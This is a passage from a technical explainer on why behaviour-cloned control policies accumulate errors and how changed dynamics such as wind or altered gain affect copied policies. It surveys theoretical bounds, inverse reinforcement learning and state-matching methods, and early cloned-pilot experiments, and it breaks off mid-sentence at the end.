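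*TaSIL* (Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) requires stability only from the expert. Consider a tube of radius r around the expert's path. With the exponential form of stability, the learner stays inside the tube if its action differs from the expert's by at most r(1 − ρ)/C everywhere in the tube. While the learner is inside, its errors act as small disturbances to the expert's control, and the expert's stability keeps the run inside for another step. In the lane example, the allowed difference is r/2. Learner A is always wrong by 1 millimetre, so it stays inside a tube of radius 2 millimetres, which is exactly where its offset settles. Learner B's error at an offset r is 0.6r plus 1 millimetre, which exceeds r/2 for every r, so it fails the condition for a tube of any radius.

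Ordinary recordings show the expert only along the centre of the tube. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that this is enough for plain cloning if halving a small disturbance more than halves its effect. In the lane example, and in linear systems generally, the effect is proportional to the disturbance, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Their remedy is to match derivatives, as Aboudonia and Hovakimyan later did for their drone, which controls the learner's behaviour slightly off the path. Both methods assume that the expert is stable under small disturbances.

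### Two systems that look the same in the recordings

A learner that does not know the dynamics cannot check whether its policy is stable. Simchowitz and colleagues derive exponential growth from two stable systems that such a learner cannot tell apart. Each has a state with two coordinates, p and q, and an action with two parts, u and v. With the values from their formal proof, the next state is:

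- System 1: p′ = 1.25p + 0.375q + u and q′ = −0.375p + 0.5q + v
- System 2: p′ = −0.9375p + 0.375q + u and q′ = 0.5q + v

Each system has its own expert:

- Expert 1: u = −1.25p − 0.375q and v = 0.375p
- Expert 2: u = 0.9375p − 0.375q and v = 0

Both systems are stable without any control. In system 1, p would grow by a quarter at each step on its own, but a positive p lowers q, and a negative q lowers p. In system 2, p changes sign and shrinks by about 6% at every step. Each system is even more stable with its own expert, as p becomes zero after one step and q halves at every step.

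Suppose every recording in this part of the state space starts with p = 0. Both experts then choose u = −0.375q and v = 0, and in both systems the next state is p′ = 0 and q′ = q/2. So the recordings from the two systems are identical, however many there are.

The experts differ only in how they respond to p, and each response is wrong for the other system. At each step, expert 2 multiplies p by 2.19 in system 1, and expert 1 multiplies it by −2.19 in system 2. In both cases, a displacement of one millimetre grows to about 2.5 metres in ten steps.

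The learner could try a compromise between the two systems. If it copies the recorded actions, its policy has the form u = ap − 0.375q, where the recordings give no information about a. System 1 then multiplies p by 1.25 + a, so it is stable only for a between −2.25 and −0.25. System 2 multiplies p by a − 0.9375, so it is stable only for a between −0.06 and 1.94. These ranges do not overlap, so no value of a stabilizes both systems. The best compromise is a ≈ −0.16, but the magnitude of p still grows by about 9% per step in both systems.

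Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not reproduce the recorded action u = −0.375q. That action causes the trouble in system 1 because it cancels the effect of q that normally limits p. The expert replaces this natural correction with its own, which never appears in the recordings.

The argument requires the learner to make some initial error in p, so half of the runs start in a separate region where the right action is a curved function that the learner can only estimate from examples. The expert's action there takes p exactly to zero, but the learner's estimate leaves p slightly off zero. Smooth transitions join the two regions. The argument also extends to smooth nonlinear policies, because they are almost linear near p = q = 0.

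### The exponential lower bound

The theorem compares demonstration error with execution error for n recordings. Let ε_n = n^(−s/k), where k is the number of variables in the curved function and s ≥ 2 measures how smooth it is. In the family of problems that Simchowitz and colleagues construct, some learning method always achieves a demonstration error of order ε_n. But for any method that produces what they call *simple* policies, at least one problem in the family has

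execution error ≥ c × min{ 1.05^H ε_n , 1/(ML²) }.

L limits how steeply the policy's average action changes with the state, M limits how sharply that relationship curves, and c depends only on k and s. The next table gives the growth factor, with durations for a policy that, like Kieto's, acts 20 times a second.

| Horizon H | Duration | 1.05^H |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 seconds | 11 |
| 100 | 5 seconds | 132 |
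| 200 | 10 seconds | about 17,000 |

If s = k = 2, then ε_n = 1/n. As long as the cap 1/(ML²) does not apply, doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 steps requires 132 times as many recordings to keep the bound the same, compared with four times as many under the quadratic bound for discrete actions.

The cap exists because a learner can avoid the instability by acting differently from the expert in the recorded states, as the do-nothing policy does. This produces an error of at least order 1/(ML²), however long the run. If ε_n is 0.001 and the cap is 1, the exponential term reaches the cap after about 142 steps. The theorem establishes a rate of growth, but it can't be used to predict the error of a particular machine because it doesn't give a numerical value for c.

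A companion theorem shows that, in problems where the expert's cost is zero, an error of this order occurs with at least some fixed probability, so the large errors are not confined to rare cases.

### What the bound covers

A policy is simple if its average action changes smoothly with the state, any random noise it adds has the same distribution in every state, and it uses only the current state, not the time or the history. An ordinary neural network trained on squared error is a simple policy, with or without fixed Gaussian noise added to its output.

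The bound holds however training uses the recordings, so it applies to behaviour cloning, to inverse reinforcement learning without further trials, and to *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns from a fixed set of recordings and their costs. Knowing the cost function does not help, but knowing the dynamics would, because the learner could then search only policies that keep the system stable, although the computation might be impractical.

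Simchowitz and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show how policies that break one of the conditions can escape. Let x(t+1) = ±1.1x(t) + u(t), where the sign is fixed but unknown. Any smooth deterministic policy responds to small offsets with roughly u = ax, and no single a is stable for both signs. Several other policies avoid the exponential growth:

- A policy that uses the time can alternate between u = −1.1x and u = 1.1x. One of the two actions removes the offset completely. If the wrong one comes first, the offset grows by a factor of 2.2 before the other removes it.
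- A policy with a memory can work out the sign from the first step and then apply the right correction.
- A policy that tosses a coin between the two actions has a 50% chance of removing the offset at each step. Bad luck ten times in a row makes the offset over 2,600 times larger, but the chance of this is only about 1 in 1,000. If an offset can cost at most 1 per step, a starting offset of 0.001 has an expected cost of no more than about 0.002 at any step.
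- A policy that is not smooth can choose between the two actions according to the size of the offset, using bands that become ever narrower towards zero. A wrong action soon moves the offset into a band where the policy chooses the right one.

These examples show the limits of the theorem and are not practical controllers. For a broad class of policies whose noise does depend on the state, the researchers prove a weaker bound. The error still grows exponentially at first, but this growth is guaranteed only up to a certain level. That level falls as the number of recordings rises, though more slowly than ε_n does. Action chunking also breaks one of the conditions, because the later actions in a chunk do not depend on the current state.

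### Systems that are unstable without control

Everything so far concerns systems that settle down by themselves. The learner faces a harder problem if a system is stable only while the expert controls it. Tu and colleagues give a simple example in which two of the coordinates double at every step unless the policy cancels them. The expert cancels both at once. Almost every run starts displaced in the first of these coordinates, and only one run in m starts displaced in the second.

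With m recordings, the chance that the rarer start never appears is more than one in six. If it never appears, a policy that ignores that coordinate fits all the recordings perfectly. When the rare start does occur, the displacement doubles at every step. The average imitation error over H steps is therefore at least 4(2^H − 1)/m, which is above 4,000 for 1,000 recordings and 20 steps.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no way of choosing a policy from the recordings works in general, although a different policy that fits the same recordings could avoid this particular failure. They construct unstable systems in which the execution error of any offline method is at least of order min{2^H ε_n, 1}. Ten steps can therefore multiply the error by about 1,000. The result covers policies that have memory, use arbitrary randomness or change abruptly.

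The proof requires at least 43 state variables for a horizon of 100, and this minimum rises slowly with the horizon. In one dimension, alternating or tossing a coin would still help. The expert stabilizes each of these systems, so errors can grow exponentially even when the demonstrations are good and the machine is well controlled.

### Demonstrations that cover more states

The lower bound for stable systems depends on recordings in which p is always zero. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove a positive result for expert data that is well spread. This means that the expert's states fill a region of the state space, that their density does not change abruptly within it, and that few of them lie near its edge. If the expert keeps the system stable, both policies are smooth and the demonstration error is already small, then

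execution error ≤ K × H × (demonstration error + √e),

where e is the probability of a state near the edge. K depends on the number of state variables, the smoothness of the policies and the stability constants, but not on the horizon. Plain behaviour cloning is enough, and the system may be unstable without control. Since the demonstration error is itself a sum over H steps, a constant error per step gives growth of order H², as with discrete actions.

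The proof relies on smoothness. If two smooth policies agree closely on average over a region that the recorded states cover well, they cannot differ much near a typical recorded state. The learner's actions are therefore close to the expert's throughout a tube around most of the expert's paths, and the result of Pfrommer and colleagues implies that the learner stays inside that tube.

A good expert tends to reduce this spread. In the lane example, a car that starts 25 centimetres off centre is only about a quarter of a millimetre off after ten steps, so the later part of each recording covers almost no off-centre positions. Simchowitz and colleagues note that, if the expert follows the same rule at every step, it is enough for the states from all steps combined to be well spread. Varied starting positions can then provide the coverage. Adding noise to the expert's actions during recording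 can also provide it.

### A simulation of the construction

Simchowitz and colleagues tested several learning methods on a slightly milder version of system 1, with four state variables. They trained each policy on 8,192 recorded runs and tested it from 80 starting states over up to 32 steps. The score was the largest displacement in p so far in the run, which is zero for the expert.

Standard cloning with squared error did badly, and its errors compounded strongly. During training, its loss on held-out recordings fell while its displacement in use rose, so choosing the version with the lowest held-out loss would not have helped. If a policy copies the recorded actions but ignores p, the milder system multiplies p by 1.125 at each step, which would enlarge a displacement about 43 times over 32 steps.

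A *diffusion policy*, which generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting value, did better than standard cloning. Carrying out its actions in chunks of four or eight improved the results further and avoided exponential growth in error.

Yet every learned policy eventually did worse than both applying no control and applying random inputs. These two baselines produced larger displacements than the learned policies at first, but the displacements did not build up because the system is stable without control.

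This comparison is somewhat unfair to the learned policies, because the score doesn't measure whether the actions resemble the expert's. The theorem's cost function also penalises departures from the expert's actions near the origin, where doing nothing would score badly. The simulation still shows that the learned policies introduced the instability. Simchowitz and colleagues connect this to earlier experimental work, which also attributed the difficulty of cloning to feedback between a system and an imperfect policy rather than to unstable dynamics.

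### How closely real robots match the worst case

Some features of the construction are common in practice. In many robot arms, the policy sets a target position and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* explains that this makes the system stable when the target position is treated as the action. The theorem for stable systems then applies, so the low-level controller does not by itself prevent errors from growing exponentially. If the policy sets motor torques directly, the system may not even be stable. Skilled demonstrations also tend to stay close to one path, so the recordings don't show how the expert would correct a deviation.

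Other features are less typical. The two experts respond to p in opposite ways, but their recordings don't show the difference. On a real robot, sensor noise, varied starting positions and small slips usually cause the expert to make some corrections that are recorded. Engineers also often know roughly how the machine responds, which may be enough to exclude one of the two systems. The theorem guarantees only that each learning method fails on some problem in the family, and it doesn't establish how common such problems are.

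Experiments by Tu and colleagues suggest that cloned policies are often stable without special measures. On a simple linear system, adding a penalty for instability during training made a small difference, and only when the expert was nearly unstable and data was scarce. A second test used a ten-variable system whose stability the researchers could adjust. With 250 recordings of 100 steps, the median gap between the final states of the expert and the cloned policy rose from 0.34 in the most stable setting to 2.07 in the least stable. The penalty reduced these gaps to 0.15 and 1.90. The runs began at random positions in all ten dimensions, so the recordings covered far more of the state space than those in the two-system construction. The researchers report the same link between stability and ease of learning for a simulated four-legged robot walking sideways while random forces pushed it.

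The Walker2d results of Foster and colleagues also suggest this. If errors were guaranteed to grow by a factor of 1.05 per step, the growth would have been obvious between 50 and 500 steps, unless the errors had already reached their cap. Walker2d therefore seems to lack either the unstable feedback or the gap in coverage that the construction needs.

Comparing machines by their number of decisions can also be misleading. At 20 decisions a second, growth of 5% per step doubles an error every 0.7 seconds. If the same closed loop ran at 40 decisions a second, the growth per step would be about 2.5%, and the doubling time would stay the same. For a physical robot, it is more useful to compare the length of the task in seconds with the time its closed loop takes to double a small error. Engineers can measure this time by displacing the robot slightly while the learned policy is running.

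## What changed dynamics do to a copied policy

A change in dynamics can harm a copied policy in three ways, which need different remedies. The example of a craft with a single state variable is enough to show how they differ.

### Three effects on one craft

Let x be the craft's sideways distance from its course in metres, u the control action, and w the distance that the wind pushes the craft at each step:

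x(t+1) = x(t) + g·u(t) + w

The *gain*, g, is how far one unit of control moves the craft. The expert flew in still air, with g = 1 and w = 0, and used the halving rule from the lane example, u = −0.5x.

If a steady wind pushes the craft one metre per step (w = 1), a perfect copy of the expert's rule makes the next offset x/2 + 1. The craft drifts towards an offset of 2 metres, where the one-metre correction cancels the wind. The expert's old action is no longer right in this wind; u = −0.5x − 1 would bring the craft back to its course. The closed loop is still stable, because the wind shifts every run equally and the gap between two runs still halves at each step.

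The same wind does far more damage to a learner whose recordings all stay within a centimetre of the course. The policy "do nothing", u = 0, fits those recordings almost perfectly, since it never differs from the expert's action by more than half a centimetre. Under this policy, the craft drifts one metre per step in the wind and is 100 metres off course after 100 steps. The wind has pushed it into states absent from the data, where the expert would have corrected by up to 50 metres.

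The distances from the course after each of the 100 steps add up to 5,050 metres for "do nothing", 198 for the perfect copy and zero for the expert in still air. Poor copying therefore accounts for 4,852 metres of the loss, and the old rule for the other 198. Recordings with larger offsets could remove most of the loss from poor copying, but none of the loss from the old rule.

A change in the gain can make stable feedback unstable. Suppose the air is still but g = 5, perhaps because the craft is flying faster and the same rudder angle pushes it further. The expert's rule now multiplies the offset by 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −1.5 at each step. The craft swings from side to side, and an offset of 1 centimetre grows to about 58 centimetres in ten steps. The worse copy, "do nothing", performs better here because it leaves the offset at 1 centimetre.

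The copied rule multiplies an offset by 1 − g/2 at each step, so it is stable only for g between 0 and 4. Some changes help. At g = 2, the copy removes an offset in one step, which the expert never did.

The change a copy tolerates also depends on how firmly the expert steered, and demonstrations that prepare it for a change in gain may leave it more exposed to wind. If the expert's rule is u = −kx, the copy is stable for a gain g between 0 and 2/k and settles w/(gk) metres off course in a steady wind w. With a gentle expert (k = 0.2), the copy tolerates a gain of up to 10, but when g = 1 and w = 1 it settles 5 metres off course instead of 2.

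### The case for copying the goal

If the right action depends on the dynamics, it may be better to learn the expert's goal by inverse reinforcement learning than to copy the expert's actions. Ng and Russell (2000) derived three algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Abbeel and Ng (2004) used the idea to learn tasks from an expert in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They give the example of highway driving, where following the expert's path would fail because the traffic is different each time. They also refer to reinforcement learning's presupposition that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

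The craft illustrates the attraction, because the same goal produces different actions when the dynamics change. Suppose the expert was minimising the total of x² + 2u², which combines distance from the course with control effort. For g = 1 and still air, the best rule over a long run is exactly u = −0.5x. For g = 5, minimising the same total gives roughly u = −0.19x, which shrinks an offset to about 7% of its size at each step. In the wind, it gives u = −0.5x − 1.

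However, this is a presupposition rather than a result. The argument holds only if the recordings reveal the right reward, the agent can work out new actions for the new dynamics, and the expert's goal remains appropriate. A pilot who values staying on course in light wind may prefer to land in a storm, and calm-weather recordings contain no evidence of that preference.

### Whether the recordings reveal the reward

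Ng and Russell describe the set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. As long as the dynamics stay fixed, an agent can imitate the expert by optimizing any of these functions that recovers the expert's policy. Under new dynamics, optimizing different ones can lead to different actions.

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) trace the difficulty to reward shaping, which adds γΦ(x′) − Φ(x) to the reward at each step. Here x is the current state, x′ is the next state, Φ is any function of the state, and γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. When γ = 1, the additions over a run cancel except for a term at the start and one at the end. Shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so one cannot tell from the expert's behaviour whether an inferred reward includes shaping.

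Adding 2x′² − 2x² to the craft's cost at each step turns x² + 2u² into (x + 2u)² under the expert's dynamics, x′ = x + u. The new cost is zero when u = −0.5x, so it only penalises departures from the expert's action. The expert's rule minimises both costs, and no recording from still air can distinguish them. But substituting x + u for x′ built the old dynamics into the new cost, so minimising it with g = 5 still gives u = −0.5x, and the craft swings out of control as before.

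Fu and colleagues avoid this by allowing the learned reward to depend only on the state. They prove that if the true reward also depends only on the state, any learned reward that makes the expert's policy optimal differs from the true one by at most a constant, so it is correct under any dynamics. The proof requires the original dynamics to link all the states. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

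The craft's expert does not meet the first condition, because its cost, x² + 2u², depends on the action u. If only position mattered, the best rule would remove an offset in one step instead of halving it. Halving is optimal under a state-only reward only if that reward is constant, which makes every policy optimal. The same problem arises with an expert who saves fuel, avoids jerky movements or protects the motors.

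*State Alignment-based Imitation Learning* gives an even simpler case with two states. At each step an agent can stay or switch, and the expert always switches. Fu and colleagues' method represents the value of a step as one number for the current state plus another for the next state. To favour leaving state 1, the next-state number must be higher for state 2 than for state 1, but favouring the switch back requires the reverse. No reward of this form can do both unless the state also includes where the agent was before.

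### What a learned reward achieves in new surroundings

Fu and colleagues' method, AIRL, alternates between training a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from the learner's and training the learner's policy to increase a reward derived from that classifier. The classifier has separate parts for the state-only reward and for shaping, so the researchers can discard the shaping part and use the reward in other environments.

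They first tested it on random problems with 16 states and four actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward, and a policy optimised for that reward under new dynamics performed as well as possible. A version whose reward could also depend on the action recovered a shaped reward, and the policy it led to under the new dynamics was only slightly better than random choice.

In a second test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. The expert passed a wall on its left side, but in the test maze that route was closed and the open one was on the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The copied policy and the policies trained on rewards that could depend on the action headed for the blocked route.

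The researchers also trained a simulated ant to run, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A policy copied from the intact ant scored −58.8 and did not move the ant forward. With a new policy trained on the learned reward, the ant turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130.3. This was far better than the copied policy, but less than half the 315.5 achieved by training on the true reward.

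Restricting the reward to states lowers performance when the dynamics match the expert's. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with an unrestricted one.

### Replanning requires the new dynamics

A planner that has the correct cost x² + 2u² but still assumes there is no wind will compute u = −0.5x and settle 2 metres off course, just like the copy. To do better, it needs information about the wind.

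If the measurements are exact, two steps with different actions are enough to find the craft's w and g. For example, if u = 0 moves it 1 metre to the right and u = −1 moves it 4 metres to the left, then w = 1 and g = 5. The dynamics of machines with many joints and contacts are much harder to identify, so the experiments usually let the learner practise under the new dynamics. Fu and colleagues trained the ant's new policy by trial and error on its altered body.

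Such practice can take a long time. In one experiment in *State Alignment-based Imitation Learning*, a simulated ant learned to cross a maze in a million steps, which would take about 14 hours at 20 decisions a second. This makes comparisons between these methods and behaviour cloning uneven, because cloning needs no trials. Practice is feasible for a permanent change, such as a heavier body that engineers can simulate, but a brief change, such as a gust of wind, may end before training begins.

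### Matching the expert's states

Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as an expert even if it never recovers the expert's reward. They assumed the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the situation, so two policies with the same average features earn the same reward, whatever the weights are.

State matching follows similar reasoning. The learner tries to pass through the states that the expert visited and uses whatever actions its own dynamics require. For the craft, the expert's recordings show each offset x followed by x/2. The action that produces this change is

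u = (−x/2 − w)/g,

which is −x/2 − 1 in the wind and −x/10 when g = 5. The first returns the craft to its course, and the second keeps it stable.

To use this formula, the learner must estimate g and w, and the recordings must show how the expert handled offsets. If they cover only x near zero, "stay where you are" fits them almost as well as "halve the offset". Staying put causes no drift if the wind estimate is exact, but if it is 1% too low, the craft drifts a metre in 100 steps because nothing corrects the accumulated error.

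*State Alignment-based Imitation Learning* uses a trained version of this formula. One network predicts the state that should come next. A second, the *inverse dynamics model*, estimates which action will produce that state. It first learns from random movements of the learner's own body. Reinforcement learning then improves the policy, with an extra reward for staying close to the expert's states overall.

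In that study, the ants that could barely move under behavioral cloning scored 551 with a heavier body and 1,042 with shortened front legs. State alignment scored 5,608 and 3,306 on the same two bodies. Cloning did better on an ant with a tenth of the original density, scoring 4,937 to state alignment's 4,335, so copied actions can still work well enough after some changes in dynamics.

The gains depended on careful tuning of one setting, which controls how much random variation the state-predicting network uses in training. On the heavy ant, the final score was 5,208 with this setting at 0.1, but 282 at 0.2 and 399 at 0.005. The comparison with AIRL is also less informative than it looks, because the altered dynamics do not explain AIRL's failure. It scored −62 on the heavy ant, but it had already scored −394 on the unaltered ant with 50 recordings.

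Gangwani and Peng (2020), in *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, avoid the need for an inverse model. Their method, I2L, works in a cycle:

1. The learner practises under its own dynamics and records its runs.
2. A scoring network compares the states in each run with the expert's, and the method keeps the five runs that come closest.
3. The learner imitates both the states and the actions of these five runs, which improves its next attempts.

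So the learner copies actions that have already worked on its own body. Gangwani and Peng gave it a single expert recording of 1,000 states, without actions, and compared it with two other methods that also ignore the expert's actions, one that matches individual states and one that matches pairs of successive states. In each cell below, the first score is for training under the expert's dynamics and the second is for the changed dynamics.

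| Simulated body and change | Compared method | Its scores | I2L scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, double density | Individual states | 5,974 → 923 | 5,240 → 3,975 |
| Hopper, triple joint friction | Individual states | 2,130 → 810 | 2,751 → 2,084 |
| Half-Cheetah, half gravity | Pairs of states | 5,082 → 1,518 | 5,240 → 4,155 |
| Walker2d, half gravity | Pairs of states | 3,122 → 2,995 | 4,107 → 3,547 |
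| Ant, half gravity | Pairs of states | 3,452 → 594 | 3,320 → 1,617 |

I2L kept at least three quarters of its score in every row except the last, where it lost half. The compared methods also ignore the expert's actions, but they lost most of their scores in four of the five rows, so ignoring those actions does not by itself solve the problem. Methods that used the expert's actions generally performed worse than I2L too, despite having more information.

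*Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) compares states in a learned representation that should reflect how the environment moves from one state to another. It reports better results than several earlier methods when a Half-Cheetah imitates an expert with a torso half as long.

### When the learner cannot follow the expert's path

If the wind pushes the craft 1 metre per step and its control can move it at most 0.8 metres per step, it will drift at least 20 metres in 100 steps under any policy. The craft can no longer follow the expert's path, whatever reward function or matching method is used to train it.

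Changed dynamics often make only some of the expert's steps impossible for the learner. *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (2022) points out that these steps make it hard to train a policy by matching pairs of successive states. Its method therefore trains an intermediate policy, the "advisor", under the learner's own dynamics. The advisor learns to move to reachable states close to the expert's, and the learner imitates the advisor.

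Another approach is to filter the recordings. *Learning from Observation* describes a method by Cao and Sadigh in which the inverse dynamics model returns the right action for a feasible step and "None" for an infeasible one. An accurate model of this kind can be hard to learn, so a related method directly learns a feasibility score for each demonstration.

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, give a test for whether a learner with different dynamics can match an expert's state visits, in problems with finitely many states. Let ρ(s) be the share of time the expert spends in state s, with later steps counting for less. To match ρ, the learner needs action probabilities that make the flow into each state equal what ρ requires. These requirements form a system of linear equations, and the researchers use the rank of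 its matrix to determine whether it has a solution. A usable solution must also contain no negative probabilities, which the rank does not guarantee.

Even when matching is possible, it can be the wrong aim. In Fu and colleagues' maze, most of the expert's states lay along a route that was closed in the test, though the goal could still be reached another way. Viano and colleagues construct an example in which matching succeeds but lowers performance. The expert always chooses the good action, but bad luck takes it to a bad state in, say, 10% of runs. In the learner's environment, the good action always works, so a standard learner has to choose the bad action 10% of the time to spend as much time in the bad state as the expert did.

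### Training against an opponent

To address this, Viano and colleagues train the learner against an opponent that, with probability 1 − α, takes over and chooses the worst available action. The learner adjusts its reward and policy until the combined behaviour visits the same states as the expert. In the example, an opponent that acts 10% of the time causes all the bad outcomes, so the learner can always choose the good action. Once the opponent is removed, the learner never reaches the bad state.

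The general guarantees are weaker than this example suggests. For the standard method, the loss caused by mismatched demonstrations is at most

γ R d / (1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest absolute reward and d measures how much the probabilities of the next state differ between the two environments, at the state and action where they differ most. With γ = 0.99, this limit exceeds the largest possible loss once d is above about 0.02, which corresponds to moving 1% of the probability to other next states. If the dynamics contain no randomness, as with the craft, even a wind of one millimetre gives d its maximum value of 2, because the next states never coincide. The usual guarantee for the robust method adds a further term for the opponent's strength, so it is looser still.

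Viano and colleagues tested the robust method on small grids where a random jump sometimes replaced the intended move. They varied the probability of a jump from 0 to 20% for the expert and from 0 to 10% for the learner. The standard method deteriorated as the two environments became more different, while the robust method stayed closer to the best achievable result. When the mismatch was small, training against an opponent could make the learner too cautious and therefore slightly worse. If the opponent was too weak, performance declined as it did with the standard method.

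Choosing the opponent's strength therefore requires at least a rough idea of how much the dynamics differ. The opponent also acts through the learner's own controls, so it cannot reproduce every disturbance. For example, an opponent that can move the craft at most 0.8 metres per step does not prepare it for a wind that pushes it 1 metre per step.

*When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) applies a similar idea without any practice in the new environment. It searches a family of policies for the one with the smallest imitation error under the worst dynamics within a set distance of the original dynamics. This gives weight to states that the expert would reach only after the dynamics change, but the error is still measured against the expert's original policy. In the craft example, the method could favour −0.5x over "do nothing", but the craft would still settle 2 metres off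 course.

### Stopping when the recordings disagree

An agent with no reliable action for a new situation might do better to stop. Goel and colleagues give such an agent ordinary recordings from the old environment, along with recordings of the same expert in the new environment that show states but no actions, such as dashcam footage from another city.

The SeqRejectron algorithm picks one policy that fits all the old recordings, then a small set of other policies that fit them equally well. The agent stops as soon as any of these policies disagree. The expert's runs in the new environment help select a set that will detect problems early. To limit late detection to at most 1% of these runs, 100 policies are enough, regardless of how long the runs are or how many policies fit the data.

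Suppose the craft's recordings contain only x = 0, so "do nothing" and −0.5x both fit them exactly. The two policies disagree after the first metre of drift, so the craft stops after one step instead of drifting for 100. For deterministic policies, Goel and colleagues prove that unnecessary stops in the old environment and extra costs in the new one both become rare as the data grows. The length of a run affects this result only through the total cost the run can incur and the complexity of the policy class.

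The method does not protect against a rule that is clear from the recordings but wrong for the new dynamics. If the recordings establish the rule −0.5x beyond doubt, all the policies agree on it, and with g = 5 they still agree as the craft swings further and further off course. Goel and colleagues' measure registers no loss here, because the expert's old policy would make the craft swing just as far. The measure also adds no loss after a stop, which suits a car that can pull over better than a craft that has to stay in the air.

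## Copied pilots and drone controllers in wind

Aircraft were among the first machines controlled by cloned policies. *Learning to Fly* (Sammut, Hurst, Kedzier and Michie, 1992) cloned human pilots in a flight simulator. Three people each flew a simulated Cessna along the same route 30 times. They climbed to 2,000 feet, levelled out, turned right, turned left back towards the runway, lined up with it, descended and landed. The simulator logged the aircraft's state whenever a pilot changed a control, recording about 90,000 events in total.

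*Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning* (Sammut, 1996) describes how the team turned these logs into autopilots. A program called C4.5 built decision trees, in which a series of yes-or-no tests on the aircraft's state leads to a control setting. Each of the seven stages had separate trees for the elevator, ailerons, thrust and flaps, making 28 trees per pilot. The team built a separate autopilot for each pilot because people fly the same route differently. For example, some hold their height with the throttle and others with the elevator. Hand-written code determined when one stage ended and the next began.

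A pilot needs at least a second to respond to a sudden event, so the team paired each recorded action with the state a short time earlier. They delayed the autopilot's actions by the same amount. One pilot's take-off rule is to pull the stick back until the nose has risen 4 degrees. Because of the delay, the nose reaches about 11 degrees, which is close to what the pilot usually achieved. The rule is therefore right only for an aircraft and controller with roughly that delay.

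The autopilots could fly the whole route and land. They also flew very smoothly, because the team had pruned tree branches that reflected the pilots' slips and inconsistencies. The team kept pruning each tree until it could no longer control the aircraft, then used the smallest version that still could. They therefore selected the rules by how well they flew the aircraft in a closed loop, which is a stricter test than accuracy on held-out recordings. But the test flights followed the same plan as the recorded ones.

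A skilled pilot may be a poor source of training data. Sammut, Hurst and colleagues remarked that pilots who use the controls sparingly give few examples of recovery. The logging made this worse, since a pilot who kept the aircraft level without touching the controls added no events.

### Still air and turbulence

Later tests showed that the flight rules could not cope with much variation in the starting conditions or with disturbances along the way. Sammut calls them brittle for this reason, and says the same of the controllers that Urbančič and Bratko (1994) built to imitate operators of a simulated container crane. The operators had to carry a load on a swinging rope and set it down without any swing. The controllers sometimes outperformed the operators they had learned from, but only under conditions close to those in the recordings.

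Michie and Camacho had also cloned a pilot of a simulated F-16 fighter. In 1995 they published a correction to their report in *AI Magazine*. Camacho and Brazdil wrote in *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones* (2001) that both the Cessna and the F-16 experiments had revealed a lack of robustness.

Bratko reached a similar conclusion in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* about a wider set of tasks, including pole balancing and electrical discharge machining. Standard learning programs had produced successful clones for every task. But the clones typically did not tolerate changes in the task well enough, and there was no guarantee that a given set of recordings would yield a working clone.

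Conventional controllers can have the same problem. Camacho and Brazdil mention a 1982 automatic crane controller, derived from control theory without imitation, that was reportedly vulnerable to wind.

Arentz investigated the cause in a 1994 thesis on disturbances in behavioural cloning. Sammut explains that a pilot in still air has nothing more to do once the aircraft is at the right height and heading, so the learning program sees too few examples of how to return to them. Arentz added random disturbances to the simulator while pilots flew the training flights, and the resulting clones could cope with variations in the operating conditions. Sammut gives no figures for the improvement.

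The craft from the last section shows what turbulence adds to the recordings and where the benefit stops. Its expert halves any offset at each step, so in still air a craft that starts on course stays there. Now suppose random gusts push it sideways at every step, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The offsets then have a standard deviation of

1/√(1 − ¼) ≈ 1.15 metres.

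About 8% of the recorded steps show the expert correcting an offset of more than 2 metres, but only about one in 1,900 shows an offset of more than 4 metres. A learner can use these recordings to learn how to recover from gusts like those in training, but they contain almost nothing about much stronger ones. A learner that has found the straight line u = −0.5x will still extrapolate correctly, but a decision tree may not, because it gives the same action for every offset beyond its last test.

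### Clones without goals

In *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (1999), Bain and Sammut traced the brittleness to a more basic cause, the clones' lack of any representation of goals. A pilot who is below the intended height knows that the aircraft has to climb, and can add throttle or raise the nose. The clone has only a rule that connects a situation with an action. They argued that training with disturbances helps somewhat, but that a clone that does not represent how actions serve a goal cannot choose flexibly in an entirely new situation.

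Bratko adds that the operator's goal may also be missing from the data. An operator's action depends on both the state of the machine and what the operator is trying to do, but only the state appears in the log. The same state can therefore have different correct actions.

How much this matters depends on what changes. The craft's rule u = −0.5x contains no explicit goal, but it still brings the craft back after a gust because the course at x = 0 is built into it. If the pilot wants to fly 10 metres further to the right, the rule has to change to u = −0.5(x − 10), and an explicit goal makes that change easy. For gusts along an unchanged route, Arentz's result suggests that better coverage can be enough.

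Stirling's CHURPS method (1995), an early alternative to cloning, takes the goals directly from an expert. The expert estimates how strongly each control affects each quantity of interest, from 0 to 1. A planner then chooses a control for every combination of small and large deviations, including cases where some controls have failed. C4.5 compresses the plans into decision trees, and a conventional controller carries out the chosen correction.

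Bain and Sammut report that CHURPS flew the simulated aircraft more smoothly and robustly than the clones did, but it also needed much more information. The 1992 instruction for the left turn was to turn back towards the runway until the compass heading was between 140 and 180 degrees, whereas CHURPS needed target values for roll, pitch, airspeed and climb rate, each with a permitted deviation. Much of the added robustness may come from this extra information.

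Bain and Sammut wanted the same separation of goals and actions with less work for the expert. Their method, GRAIL, learns two sets of rules from recorded flights:

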